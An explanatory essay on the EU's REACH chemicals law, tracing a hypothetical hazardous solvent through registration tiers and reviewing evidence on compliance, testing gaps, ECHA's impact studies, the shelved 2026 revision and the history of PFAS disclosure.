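Suppose a company invents a solvent for cleaning machine parts. The solvent can cause birth defects, but nobody knows this yet.

**At 5 tonnes a year**, the company asks the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) whether anyone has already registered the solvent. Nobody has, so the company pays for the basic tests and submits a dossier. ECHA then has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete. Under Article 20, this check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data. If ECHA raises no objection in that time, the company can start production.

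The company has borne the burden of production, but no official has had to decide whether the solvent is safe, so nobody has borne a burden of persuasion. The basic tests don't examine unborn animals, so the company has complied with the law without learning that the solvent causes birth defects.

**At 12 tonnes**, the company has to add the second group of tests and write a chemical safety report. The report covers the solvent's hazards to people and the environment, its physical hazards such as flammability, and whether it persists in nature and builds up in living things. If the solvent is hazardous, the company must also estimate exposure and risk for each use it has identified. The company then has to control the risks "identified in the chemical safety assessment". At this tonnage, REACH has a risk-identification rule much like those for AI developers.

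Suppose the company skips the screening test for reproductive effects and argues instead that a chemically similar solvent has already passed one. Toxicologists call this read-across, and it can be good science, but here the argument is weak. The dossier still passes the completeness check, because ECHA checks only that the company has entered something under the heading for that test.

A competitor now wants to import 20 tonnes of the same solvent. It has to ask ECHA about earlier registrations and may not repeat any study on vertebrates, so it asks the first company for the results and pays a share of the cost. If the companies can't agree on a price, ECHA can let the newcomer use the results once it has paid a share, and the first company can claim an equal split in court, which would be €45,000 each for a €90,000 study. The two normally file their data jointly through a lead registrant,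 but a company can submit data separately if a joint submission would be disproportionately expensive or reveal trade secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant about the data. Because the cost is shared, companies have less reason to wait for a competitor to pay for the tests. After 12 years, other companies can use the submitted study summaries for their own registrations.

ECHA can also carry out a compliance check to see whether the information meets the legal requirements. ECHA's *What is Compliance Check?* distinguishes overall checks, which cover everything necessary for safe use, from targeted ones, which may look at only a few endpoints. ECHA doesn't have to check every dossier. REACH originally required it to check at least 5% in each volume band, and the EU raised this minimum to 20% in 2020. There is no time limit, so ECHA could reject the read-across argument years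 later and demand the missing test.

To require the missing test, ECHA has to explain why the dossier falls short, give the company 30 days to comment and let the member states propose changes. Meanwhile, the solvent stays on sale. If the company never supplies the test, ECHA has no legal mandate to revoke the solvent's market access after a compliance check (ECHA, 2019). Enforcement is up to national authorities.

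**At 150 tonnes**, the company needs a 90-day study and a full study of effects on unborn animals. It submits proposals for these tests and waits for permission to run them. ECHA publishes proposals for tests on vertebrates and gives outsiders 45 days to send in existing studies that might make a new one unnecessary. For a new substance, ECHA has 180 days from the submission to prepare a draft decision, which goes to the company and the member states for comment. The company can keep selling the solvent throughout, so for the most demanding tests it can enter the market with a plan to collect the data.

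When the company finally runs the study, exposed rats give birth to malformed young. The company has to update its registration, reclassify the solvent and send its customers a new safety data sheet. The study revealed a hazard that nobody suspected, and REACH required it without officials needing any grounds for suspicion. But workers may have used the solvent for years by then, and an earlier screening test might have given a warning.

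At 1,500 tonnes, the company has to propose further studies. Suppose that by then the Dutch authorities have noticed that the solvent's structure resembles that of chemicals known to interfere with hormones. ECHA and the member states maintain a rolling plan of suspect substances, and the country responsible for one of them can demand information beyond the standard lists. This *substance evaluation* is the most flexible part of REACH, because officials can design a request around a particular concern.

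However, a substance goes on the plan only if there are grounds for considering it a risk, and the evaluating country must give reasons for its request within 12 months. The company must then supply the information. The old TSCA had a similar requirement, but this one is easier to meet because the authorities start with the company's data and can act on something as simple as a structural resemblance.

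### Listing, authorisation and restriction

The birth defects in rats could also put the solvent on the list of substances of very high concern. This list is for chemicals that cause cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction, chemicals that persist and build up in living things, and others of equivalent concern, such as some that disrupt hormones. Any member state can propose a substance, and so can ECHA if the Commission asks it to. If anyone comments on the proposal, it goes to a committee of member states, and the Commission decides if the committee can't agree unanimously. At this stage, the burden is still on the authorities to show that the solvent meets the criteria.

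Once the solvent is listed, suppliers have to provide more information about it, but it isn't banned. The Commission can then move it to a second list, in Annex XIV, and set a *sunset date*. After that date, nobody may sell or use the solvent, even in quantities below one tonne, without an authorisation for the particular use. Some uses, such as scientific research, are exempt.

Here the burden of persuasion moves to the company. To get an authorisation, it has to show that it adequately controls the risk from cleaning machine parts with the solvent. This route is closed for some substances, including those that persist in the environment and build up in living things, and those for which scientists can't determine a safe level of exposure. For these, the company has to show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that there is no suitable alternative. An authorisation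 covers only named uses and is reviewed after a set time.

Doubt can be enough to defeat an application. In *Sweden v Commission* (2019), the EU's General Court annulled an authorisation for pigments containing lead because the Commission had granted it while still uncertain whether suitable alternatives existed. The court held that the applicant had to prove there were none. But if the solvent's maker applies in time, usually at least 18 months before the sunset date, it can keep selling the solvent until the Commission decides.

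The authorities could instead propose a *restriction*, which might ban the solvent in consumer products or limit its concentration in a cleaning fluid. Restrictions can apply at any volume, and the substance doesn't have to be on either list. Two expert committees give opinions on the risks and on the social and economic effects, and the Commission then decides. Applegate observes that the burden largely returns to the authorities, because they have to produce a dossier showing that EU-wide action is needed. Much of the data for that dossier comes from the company's registration, but if the authorities can't show that action is needed, the solvent stays on the market.

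### Does REACH make companies prove safety?

People often describe REACH as a law that makes companies prove their chemicals are safe before selling them. Liebler writes in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that it places "an affirmative burden to prove chemical safety" on manufacturers. Adelman and Applegate use similar language, and ECHA has said that REACH places the burden of proof on industry.

Applegate describes the general approach as a demonstration of safety. That description fits the law's stated principle better than its procedure. Article 1 makes manufacturers, importers and users responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm. But a company can satisfy the registration rules with a complete dossier that no official has judged, and Applegate quotes the Commission's own explanation that registration "does not imply any form of approval". The safety report comes closer to a demonstration,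 but a company doesn't have to write one below 10 tonnes, and above that it decides for itself whether its argument is convincing.

Only authorisation requires the company to convince an official before it can continue. According to Applegate, ECHA initially expected to register about 30,000 chemicals and to require authorisation for about 1,500, or one in 20. Those would be chemicals the authorities already knew to be hazardous. If nobody has discovered a substance's hazard, it doesn't get onto the authorisation list, so the strictest part of REACH doesn't apply to it.

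REACH makes companies supply data on nearly all the substances registered under it and prove their case for a few. Adelman concluded in 2010 that for most chemicals it was more a change of rhetoric than of substance. That seems too harsh as a description of the rules, because under the old American law a company could sell a chemical for decades without producing any toxicity data. This comparison doesn't address whether the data REACH requires is any good.

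### Why a company may prefer not to know

Lawyers call a rule *information-forcing* if it makes a party worse off for withholding information it could supply. Applegate explains that this effect depends on whether a product is allowed on the market by default. A maker that must prove its case before selling a product has a reason to do research. If the product instead stays on the market until the government proves a case, research can only hurt the maker, who does better by keeping results secret or not looking for them.

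The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, on whose work Applegate draws, made a similar argument about lawsuits in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue over an illness have to prove that a particular chemical caused it, which they usually can't do without research on that chemical. Often only the manufacturer has much reason or money to do the research. A company that studies its product may therefore be paying for evidence that its victims will use against it.

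Suppose the solvent would earn its maker €10 million over its lifetime. A thorough test costs €200,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard, in which case lost sales and extra safety measures would cost €5 million. On average, testing costs the company €200,000 plus a tenth of €5 million, or €700,000. If the company doesn't test, the chance that the solvent is hurting people is still 10%, but the victims might then have only a 5% chance of proving it and winning €20 million, so not testing costs an average of €100,000. A company that cared only about money would not run the test, although people might be much better off if it did.

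A duty to report known hazards doesn't solve this problem, because a company that never looks has nothing to report. The duty can even make the problem slightly worse by giving companies another reason not to look. TSCA had such a duty, and Applegate notes that the EPA largely let manufacturers judge whether a risk was substantial enough to report. Risk-identification rules for AI have the same weakness.

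A rule triggered by volume requires the company to submit test results before it can sell more than a certain quantity, so it can't avoid the cost by staying ignorant. Refusing to test means giving up most of the €10 million, while testing leaves it with €9.3 million on average. The company will therefore test whether or not it suspects a hazard, and the regulator doesn't need to suspect one either.

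There is some evidence that requiring producers to supply data works. In 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences compared the toxicity data available on different kinds of chemicals. It found large gaps in every category, but Applegate points out that they were much smaller for drugs, food additives and pesticides, whose makers had the burden of proof when applying for a licence. The comparison isn't perfect, because companies choose drugs and pesticides for their effects on living things and would study them more closely anyway.

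A volume trigger gives companies a reason to stay just below it, since a company can avoid the second group of tests by stopping at 9.9 tonnes a year. Because REACH counts each manufacturer or importer separately, ten companies could each sell 9 tonnes of the same substance a year, 90 tonnes in all, and never have to go beyond the basic tests. Volume is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a very potent chemical can do a lot of harm in small amounts.

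A company that has to submit evidence still hopes it will show no problems, so it may choose a weak read-across argument over a test that could reveal one. Adelman warns that the volume tiers and the choice of alternative methods both create opportunities for evasion. Compliance checks matter because they let ECHA make a poor argument more expensive than a proper test.

Finally, REACH removes the incentive to stay ignorant of hazards, but only for the endpoints on its lists. Article 12 requires a company to submit the listed information "as a minimum", along with any other relevant safety information it has. A company can therefore submit a complete dossier without paying for extra studies, but if it pays for one and finds a new hazard, it has to disclose the result and deal with the consequences.

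## What the evidence says about REACH

A law like REACH can work in one respect and fail in another. Companies might submit a lot of poor data, or good data that doesn't change which chemicals people use. Use of dangerous chemicals might fall, but at a cost greater than the benefit to health. The evidence is strongest on how much data companies have submitted and weakest on whether anyone is healthier as a result.

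### How much data companies have submitted

Companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations by the end of May 2018, the last deadline for older chemicals, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* Many registrations concern the same substance, because each manufacturer or importer needs its own. In February 2020, all registrations together covered 22,425 different substances. That was fewer than ECHA had expected, but the authorities had known so little about most older chemicals that even incomplete dossiers were a big change.

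Companies are still filing registrations under REACH. They submitted 18,911 new registrations and 45,189 updates between 2021 and 2025, according to CIRS Group (2026), a consultancy that summarised ECHA's latest report on how the law operates.

ECHA also uses its power to demand more information. Over the same five years, it issued 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 further items. Under the old American law, the EPA ordered tests on about 200 existing chemicals in three decades. These counts aren't quite comparable, because some of ECHA's demands may be for a missing justification rather than a new study, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

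### How many dossiers have gaps

In 2016 ECHA completed 184 new compliance checks and drafted a decision demanding more information in 168 of them (91%), according to its *Evaluation under REACH* (2017). This figure does not establish that nine in ten dossiers break the law.

But ECHA chooses most of the dossiers it checks because something about them looks worrying. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 dossiers have serious gaps, and that screening picks out 200 dossiers, including 180 of those 300. Officials will then find serious gaps in 90% of the dossiers they check, although only 30% of all dossiers have them. ECHA said its 2016 result reflected effective screening and could not be used directly to assess overall compliance.

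Ylä-Mononen (2018), then ECHA's director of evaluation, gives figures for the whole period from 2008 to 2017 in *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH*.

| Tonnes a year | Dossiers checked | Share of the band's dossiers | Checks that led to a draft demand for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 1,350 | 7.3% | 69% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 430 | 3.8% | 77% |
| 10 to 100 | 71 | 1.2% | 63% |
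| 1 to 10 | 101 | 1.5% | 31% |

Over the decade, 69% of checks led to a demand, compared with 91% in 2016. Better targeting probably explains some of the increase, but ECHA also checked some dossiers less thoroughly, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Dossiers in the lowest band may do better only because they have to cover fewer endpoints.

Screening every dossier avoids the problem of selection. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) came close to this for older substances that companies make or import in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. The researchers, at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, compared 1,814 dossiers with the legal requirements on eight endpoints, three for human health and five for the environment. They found that 58% of the dossiers fell short on at least one endpoint, 42% remained unresolved, and one passed on all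 eight.

Most of the unresolved cases involved data on a different substance or an argument that a test was unnecessary. Such arguments can be good, but an expert needs much longer to judge them than a screening allows. If the researchers were right about the failures, between 58% and nearly 100% of dossiers had a gap. ECHA's targeted checks may overstate the general failure rate, but gaps were very common among the chemicals Europe uses most.

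These figures look harsh partly because one bad endpoint fails a whole dossier, and most of the failing dossiers fell short on only one or two. The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) gives results by endpoint for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. On average, 31% of the entries for an endpoint complied with the law, at least 24% did not, and 31% were too complex to settle. If each of eight entries had an independent 24% chance of failing, 89% of dossiers would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in careless companies' dossiers, which would lower that share, but most dossiers can have a gap even when most entries are not clear failures.

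The non-profit Food Packaging Forum reports other results from the German project, presented in 2018. Non-compliance was 32% above 1,000 tonnes and 19% between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The Forum describes these as percentages of chemicals, but they are more likely percentages of endpoints, because 32% of chemicals would be hard to reconcile with the 58% that Springer and colleagues found.

### What a failed check means

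A substance may have been tested even if its dossier is non-compliant. According to Ylä-Mononen, dossiers fail mainly because of poorly justified decisions to omit a test, poorly supported use of alternatives such as read-across, and insufficient documentation. Springer and colleagues often found that the material a company had tested did not match the substance it had registered. Better paperwork could fix some of these dossiers, but others would need a new study.

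Some of the gaps are serious. In 2016, ECHA's most common demands included data on effects on unborn animals, toxicity to aquatic life and damage to genes. A company selling a solvent that causes birth defects could easily have a dossier that lacks the data on unborn animals.

Companies usually supply the information once ECHA formally demands it. By the end of 2017, ECHA had followed up 1,442 dossier evaluations and found that companies had met the requirements in 1,235 cases, or 86%. It referred the other 207 to national authorities as failures to comply, and 69 of those were still open.

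This suggests that the problem was mostly a lack of checks. By the end of 2017, ECHA had checked 4.6% of dossiers, and only the highest volume band was above the 5% minimum then in force. A company that left out an expensive test was unlikely to hear about it for years. If ECHA did find the omission, the company usually had to do little more than run the missing test, and it could keep selling the substance in the meantime.

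ECHA is now much more likely to check a dossier. It has checked about 23.5% of dossiers, according to its statistics to 2025, and CIRS Group puts coverage at 34.5% for substances above 100 tonnes. ECHA still finds substantial non-compliance and has a backlog of follow-up work. Companies also update their dossiers too slowly. In early 2017, ECHA's director wrote that companies had never updated most of the dossiers they had submitted.

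None of these figures covers chemicals that companies never registered. The "no data, no market" rule works only if someone checks imports for them. In 2024, national inspectors found that 7% of the substances they checked that were imported on their own lacked a required registration, compared with 32% of those imported in mixtures such as paints or cleaning products, according to 3E's *Concerning REACH Violations*. EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) describes this as a targeted project, so the failure rate for all imports may be lower.

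### What the additional tests revealed

For undiscovered hazards, the results of the missing tests matter most. Ylä-Mononen reports that after following up those 1,442 evaluations, ECHA flagged 73 substances for a proposed official hazard classification and 11 for substance evaluation. So roughly one evaluation in 20 produced evidence that seemed to call for a classification.

The rate was about 8% where a company had proposed a test required by its sales volume, and 3% where ECHA had demanded information after a compliance check. Someone may already have suspected a few of these hazards, and a flag only starts a process. But REACH requires these tests largely because of the volume sold, so these rates are fairly direct evidence that compulsory testing finds hazards no one had acted on.

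Substance evaluation starts with a suspicion about a substance, so it should find problems more often than checks that don't. In 137 of 268 such evaluations, just over half, the authorities concluded that the substance needed further regulation. This suggests that they choose their cases reasonably well, but the figure is weak evidence about chemicals in general because these substances were already under suspicion.

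The process was very slow at first. By August 2018, member states had evaluated 221 substances over more than five years and concluded only 25 cases. In 159 cases ECHA had asked companies for more information, which can take years to produce. The authorities have since cleared most of the backlog. Between 2021 and 2025 they published an average of 24 conclusions a year and started only about seven new cases.

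### Whether companies use fewer dangerous substances

EU consumption of chromium compounds fell drastically after some of them were added to the list of substances of very high concern in late 2010, but Europe also had severe economic problems around that time. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* (2021) uses this example to explain why a fall in consumption after a substance is listed is weak evidence that the listing caused it. Measuring the effect requires an estimate of how much companies would have used without the listing.

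One way to do this is with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of other substances that followed the same path before the listing. In this invented example, the figures are tonnes a year, and the authorities list the substance at the end of year 3:

| Year | Listed substance | Comparison A | Comparison B | Half A and half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
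| 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 45 | 70 | 80 | 75 |

Use of neither comparison substance closely matches use of the listed one, but the average of the two matches it exactly for three years. If that average is a good guide to year 4, companies would have used 75 tonnes without the listing. They used 45, which would mean the listing reduced use by 40%.

ECHA applied this idea to Swedish data, because companies in Sweden must report every year how much of each chemical they make or import. The study covers 97 hazardous substances from 1992 to 2016. By 2016, all 97 were on the list of substances of very high concern, and 36 had moved to the stricter authorisation list. ECHA compared those 36 with the others using matrix completion, a method that treats the volumes that would have occurred without the listing as gaps in a table and fills them in from patterns in the remaining data.

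Volumes were an estimated 41% or so lower than they would have been without authorisation listing (the effect was −0.528 on a natural-log scale, and *e*^−0.528 is about 0.59). The p-value was 0.042, so a result this strong would be unlikely if listing had no effect. The 90% confidence interval runs from a 3% fall to a 64% fall.

ECHA ran several checks on the method. The real and estimated volumes showed no tendency to diverge before listing. ECHA also reran the analysis as if each substance had been listed three years earlier than it was. If the method produced spurious effects, it should have found one in those three years, but it didn't (p = 0.841).

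These checks make the result fairly convincing evidence that listing had an effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. The 90% interval runs from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds, and a conventional 95% interval would be wider.

The 41% figure is also an average across substances, not a reduction in total tonnage. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 10 kilograms to 1 counts as much as a fall from 1,000 tonnes to 100. Volumes in the data vary enormously, so total tonnage could have fallen by much more or much less than 41%.

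The comparison substances could also bias the estimate in either direction. By the end of the period, they were on the list of substances of very high concern themselves. If that list already discourages use, the study understates the benefit of REACH. But if companies switched to the comparison substances from substances on the authorisation list, use of the comparison substances would rise and the effect would look too large.

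ECHA also cautions that the result may not apply outside Sweden, and that Swedish consumers may have bought imported goods that contain the same substances or were made with them. In that case, some of the exposure would have moved to workers in other countries.

ECHA's second case study used reports from industrial sites across Europe of their releases into water. After ECHA listed 1,2-dichloroethane, an industrial solvent and raw material, as a substance of very high concern, its releases were about 66% lower than those of a synthetic control made from five other pollutants. The method failed for two other groups of chemicals. For octylphenols, no combination of other pollutants closely matched releases before listing. For nonylphenols, releases did not fall sharply until two years after listing, and the result did not pass a test like the one with false dates. One clear result out of three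 is weaker evidence than the Swedish study, especially since ECHA did not account for other laws that might have reduced the releases.

Christensen, Schwöppe and Dyekjær (2019), in *Effect of some legal interventions under REACH and CLP*, looked at more countries but had no comparison group. For the 43 entries then on the authorisation list, they plotted the volumes reported in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland against three dates: when the authorities first officially recognised the hazard, when the substance joined the list of substances of very high concern, and when it joined the authorisation list. Volumes had fallen considerably over the preceding decades, but Christensen and colleagues could not say which legal step mattered most because the pattern differed between substances, countries and uses.

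The Danish-funded study helps put ECHA's result in context. Some of these chemicals had been officially classified as hazardous long before REACH, and Nordic companies had been replacing dangerous substances for years. Authorisation probably sped up a decline already under way.

Listing also can't reduce the use of a substance that isn't in use. In February 2020, the list of substances of very high concern had 303 individual substances, and no company in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) was making or importing 144 of them. Registered substances used in many countries were much less likely to be listed, even after allowing for toxicity and the amount of published research.

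Member states may have proposed substances that no European company would bother to defend. They may also have had the better motive of stopping companies from later adopting those substances as replacements for others on the list. Either way, a 41% reduction can't apply to a large part of the list.

Toxic substances were more likely to be put on the list, but so were well-studied ones. The odds of listing were about 46 times higher for a very well-studied substance than for one with no published research.

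### Health gains and costs

REACH's effects on health are hard to measure. Suppose a solvent causes 50 birth defects a year across the EU, where about 100,000 babies are born with a major defect each year. If REACH removed the solvent from the market, nobody would notice the difference in national statistics. A drop in cancers would be even harder to detect, because cancers can appear decades after exposure. REACH also applied across the whole EU, so there is no similar group of Europeans outside the law for comparison.

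Estimates of the total health gain therefore come from models rather than direct measurement. A researcher might start with a fall in exposure, use toxicity studies to predict how many cases of disease this prevents, and put a price on each case. The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003), published with the proposed law, simply assumed for illustration that REACH would reduce the total burden of disease by 0.1%, saving about 4,500 lives a year. At €1 million per life, this came to roughly €50 billion over 30 years. The Commission estimated the total cost to industry at between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion.

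On those numbers, REACH would pay for itself even if the health gain were only about a tenth of what the Commission assumed. That margin is comfortable, but it isn't evidence that the gain occurred, because the calculation doesn't depend on what companies later submitted or stopped selling.

*Development of REACH* (Ciatti, Vencovsky and colleagues, 2021), written for the German Environment Agency, reviewed the evidence on the regulation's benefits and costs. It concentrated on gaps in the evidence on benefits because several studies had already examined costs. This imbalance is to be expected, since companies have invoices for the tests they commission, but there is no similar record of the illnesses that were prevented.

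One study they reviewed, a ten-year update of the *REACH Baseline* study, calculates overall scores for the risk to workers and the quality of the data. These scores are closer to the law's real effects than an assumed percentage is, but they are still estimates of risk, not counts of sick workers.

Companies that responded to an ECHA survey spent an average of €200,000 for each use they wanted to have authorised. ECHA received about 230 applications between 2021 and 2025, so if each covered one use, the total cost was about €46 million. That total is very small for an industry with annual sales in the hundreds of billions, but €200,000 can be a lot for a small plating workshop.

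The price of an application also discourages companies from using listed substances. ECHA has received no applications for almost half of the substances on the authorisation list. Some companies presumably found it cheaper to switch to something else, and other substances may hardly have been in use. ECHA's count of applications therefore doesn't reflect the expense of redesigning or abandoning a product, which may be much larger than €200,000.

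### Innovation and trade

CIRS Group reports an average of 361 registrations of new substances a year under REACH between 2021 and 2025. Before REACH, the EU recorded about 2,700 new substances in the two decades after 1981, or roughly 135 a year. The comparison is crude, because the EU has grown since then and a new registration isn't necessarily an important invention. But it gives no sign of a sharp fall in new chemicals, although industry often warns that strict testing rules discourage companies from inventing them.

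A plausible reason for this is that REACH removed much of the advantage old chemicals had over new ones. The earlier European rules required tests on new substances from as little as 10 kilograms a year, while companies could sell most older ones with hardly any data, so they had a good reason to keep using old chemicals. REACH raised the threshold for new substances to one tonne a year and applied the same requirements to old ones. It also lets companies apply for a temporary exemption from registration for substances they use in research and development.

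Much of the other evidence on innovation comes from company surveys, such as the one the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services conducted for the Commission in *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015). Managers know best how much research time their staff spend on dossiers, but they also know that regulators will read their answers, so these surveys are better at showing where the burden falls than how large it is.

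Importers and the agents who register chemicals for foreign manufacturers now account for 81% of registrations, according to CIRS Group, and the share from EU manufacturers has fallen. According to European Outdoor Group's *ECHA*, a trade association's summary of the same official report, this suggests that the EU is importing more of its chemicals. EU manufacturers still account for 45% of registrations of new substances.

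REACH may have contributed to the shift, but it is hard to say how much. Ciatti and colleagues look at production, capital spending, the trade balance and Europe's share of world sales, all of which also respond to energy prices and competition from Asia. Imported substances need registration too, so REACH shouldn't give foreign producers much of an advantage in the European market if it is properly enforced. But an importer that skips registration gains an advantage over companies that paid for their tests.

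### ECHA's 2026 report

In June 2026 ECHA published its report on how REACH and the related law on labelling chemicals operated from 2021 to 2025. In its announcement, which Certifico (2026) reprints, ECHA says both laws continue to progress towards their objectives. ECHA has moved from collecting registrations to working systematically through the substances in its database. It says this lets the authorities identify and deal with dangerous substances more quickly, which helps to reduce emissions and exposure.

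ECHA was judging a system it runs, but the figures support some of this. CIRS Group reports that ECHA finished screening all high-tonnage dossiers and the EU added or revised official hazard classifications for 202 substances over the five years. The EU put 63 of them in the most serious categories for causing cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction. The list of substances of very high concern grew by 44 entries to 253. Some entries cover groups of chemicals, but the total is still far below ECHA's 2013 prediction that REACH would deal with 1,500 such substances.

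The report also describes several bottlenecks. Dossiers are still incomplete or out of date, and there is far too little data on the toxicity of nanomaterials. Nearly 90% of authorisation applications concerned hexavalent chromium, and a court ruling that led many users to apply individually created a serious backlog. ECHA's scientific committees have more work and fewer members. Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026) also mentions the number of substances still waiting for a full evaluation.

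Campaigners accept that there has been progress but object to the pace. HEJSupport's *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action* argues that delays to planned restrictions leave people exposed for longer than necessary. The complaint about pace fits the numbers reasonably well. ECHA's committees completed 11 opinions on restrictions in five years, although one of the proposals before them was the largest they had ever assessed.

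### Why the Commission shelved the revision

Many of these problems were known by 2020, when the Commission promised to revise REACH, but it postponed the proposal several times. In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). A month later the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told ministers there was no timetable, as Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation* reports.

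On 27 April 2026 Roswall told the European Parliament's environment committee that the Commission would not reopen the law at this point. She said companies needed certainty and predictability (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*, a report from the news agency AFP, adds that the industry was struggling with high energy costs and Asian competition. It also points to right-wing parties' gains in the 2024 European elections after they campaigned against some of the EU's environmental policies.

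Germany's chemical industry association, VCI, welcomed the decision. It argued that Europe already has one of the strictest chemicals laws in the world and that companies need less bureaucracy. Cefic, the European industry association, had called for rules based on a chemical's risk and not only its hazards, according to the flame-retardant industry group pinfa.

Critics think industry simply lobbied harder. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry representatives, and 14 with civil society groups. This shows unequal access, but not that the meetings changed anyone's mind. Table.Media's *Chemicals* (2026) reports that experts warn inaction could seriously harm health and the environment. Faulkner's *European Commission Puts Plans to Tighten Chemical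 Regulations on Hold* (2026) reports that critics also complain the EU has lost a chance to regulate families of related substances together.

Some environmental groups had also disliked the Commission's drafts. In April 2025, officials presented ideas that the Commission called a simplification. The European Environmental Bureau's *Too little, too late* said these would add red tape and delay action on dangerous substances, and that they closely followed the industry's demands. Anyone who shared that view might prefer to keep the old law.

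Britain, which kept its own version of REACH after leaving the EU, is slowing down too. In December 2025 its government confirmed plans to move the deadlines for submitting data from 2026, 2028 and 2030 to 2029, 2030 and 2031.

The Commission can still make minor changes to REACH through committees of national representatives, without a vote by the Parliament or the member states' ministers. It has also promised better enforcement against illegal products at the borders and in shops. That should help with unregistered imports, but it won't complete the dossiers of companies that registered on time but left out a test.

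## Hazards that REACH's required tests do not look for

Even a complete dossier that ECHA has checked covers only the endpoints on REACH's lists, so a substance that does harm in some other way could pass an honest assessment. *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*, a Legal Planet essay on the failures of chemicals law, estimates that 350,000 chemicals and mixtures are on sale worldwide. It says that only a handful have been properly tested, and only for effects "that we know to look for".

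The required tests cover more than a list of endpoints suggests. In a 90-day study, technicians give rats the chemical every day, then analyse their blood, weigh their organs and examine dozens of tissues under a microscope. If the chemical damages the kidneys, the study will probably show it, even if nobody suspected that it would. The harms such studies miss are mostly those that rats don't suffer, that take longer to appear or that nobody measures.

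### Gaps in the standard tests

A chemical that interferes with hormones may do its damage during a few days in the womb, and the effects may appear only in adulthood. REACH's standard lists include no test specifically for hormone disruption. Some reproductive studies can detect signs of it, such as altered thyroid hormones, but a company selling a few tonnes a year doesn't have to run them.

REACH's required tests cover the developing brain and immune system even less. The most thorough reproductive study exposes rats from before conception to adulthood, and companies normally need it only for their highest-volume substances. The laboratory can add groups of young rats to test their nervous and immune systems, but REACH requires these groups only if there is a particular concern, for example because a similar chemical damages nerves. Under the American law of 1976, officials also needed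 signs of a hazard before they could require tests for it, but the problem is smaller under REACH because European officials at least have the company's other data to start from.

REACH also deals with one substance at a time, while people absorb many at once. A safety report typically divides a person's exposure to a substance by the level it treats as safe, and accepts any result below 1. Suppose ten solvents damage the liver in the same way, and a worker absorbs 30% of the safe level of each. Each report correctly gives a ratio of 0.3, but the ratios add up to 3, so the worker's combined exposure is three times the safe level.

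The Commission considered a *mixture assessment factor* to deal with this. With a factor of 5, companies would have to keep exposure to each substance below a fifth of its safe level. The combined ratio for the ten solvents could then reach 2 at most, which is still too high but much lower than the 10 that REACH allows today.

Polymers are exempt from registration, partly because most of their molecules are too large to enter living cells easily. Companies register the building blocks of polymers, but data on these may reveal little about the finished polymer, which can wear down into tiny particles or give off other chemicals when it burns.

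| Gap | What REACH requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone disruption | No dedicated test | A separate law on labelling makes companies classify hormone disruptors (new substances since May 2025, older ones since November 2026), but only from existing data |
| Developing brain and immune system | Tests only where there is a particular concern | Unchanged |
| Mixtures | An assessment of each substance alone | No general factor; the Commission shelved the revision that might have introduced one |
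| Polymers | Registration of the building blocks | Still exempt from registration, though the EU can restrict them |

The Commission could still add tests to the lists without reopening the whole law.

### What the makers of PFAS knew

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, are synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in nature because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in rain jackets, non-stick pans, firefighting foam and medical devices. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), about 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them.

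Large-scale production of PFAS began in the 1940s. The two best-studied are PFOS, which the American company 3M made for stain repellents and other products, and PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon. Industry data pointed to possible risks to people and the environment as early as the 1960s, according to Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues in *The Unintentional Role of Chemical Regulation in Regrettable Substitution*. Legal Planet says 3M and DuPont knew about potential health problems for about 50 years, while manufacturers told the public that the chemicals were biologically inert.

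The EPA knew much less. TSCA let companies keep selling older chemicals, including PFAS, without testing them, though it required makers to report evidence of substantial risk. In 1998, 3M told the EPA that PFOS was widespread in people's blood. Dosunmu and colleagues attribute the disclosure to overwhelming evidence and pressure from one of 3M's ecotoxicologists.

Much of the evidence on PFOA reached the EPA through a lawsuit. In 2001 the lawyer for Wilbur Tennant, a farmer who was suing DuPont, sent the agency and other authorities a 972-page document asking them to act. The EPA later accused DuPont of repeatedly failing to report evidence of substantial risk between June 1981 and March 2001. DuPont paid $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.2 million on environmental projects. In 2006, 3M paid $1.5 million over its own reporting without admitting a violation.

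PFAS are now in the blood of an estimated 97% of Americans. These payments look very small compared with the more than $11 billion in American PFAS settlements in 2023 alone.

### What nobody knew

Dosunmu and colleagues write that until around 2000 the chemical industry wrongly assumed PFAS were inert. The people at 3M and DuPont who had seen the data are unlikely to have assumed this, but many companies that bought PFAS for jackets or pans presumably did.

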